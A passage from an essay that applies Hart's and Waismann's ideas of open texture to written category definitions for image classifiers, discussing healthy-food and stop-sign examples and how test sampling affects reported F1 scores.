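Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were writing about different things, although Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Waismann. Hart's doubtful vehicles, such as bicycles and roller skates, are closer to ordinary vagueness than to Waismann's giant cat. On this reading, Agile Deliberation deals with Hart's problem but not Waismann's, since its search phrases and pictures cover things people have already photographed.

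### Covering only the cases that arise

One reply to both philosophers is that a rule need only cover the cases that arise. No moderator will ever have to classify Waismann's giant cat, and a definition that handles next month's pictures is good enough. Ben-Yami's objection that Waismann relies too much on definitions supports this reply, because if ordinary use can also draw boundaries, a written rule doesn't have to anticipate everything by itself. Hart also concedes that rules work smoothly over the great mass of ordinary cases, and that some areas of conduct need only a rule with a few exceptions. The law can forbid killing outright, for example, because very little else about a situation changes how people see the killing.

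The reply is stronger for some categories than for others. For the volunteer's stop signs, whether the sign is a real one in traffic decides nearly every picture. Healthy food has no single feature that decides most cases, since dressing, sugar and portion size can all count against a dish that is otherwise full of vegetables. New combinations of these features will keep appearing in ordinary photographs, not just in cases as strange as the foam.

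The published scores don't measure how often a definition fails on the pictures that arise in practice, though researchers could measure this. Wang and colleagues sampled their test pictures by the method of Stretcu and colleagues, who took 20 from each tenth of a classifier's range of scores. Such a sample probably contains a much larger share of doubtful pictures than a typical day's uploads, so a definition with an F1 of 0.58 might do much better in use.

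On the other hand, the sample contains no pictures made after the definition was written. This may matter little for healthy food, because people don't usually take food photos to evade a classifier. But when a moderator blocks advertisers' "paid to play" pictures, the advertisers have good reason to design new ones that the definition doesn't cover.
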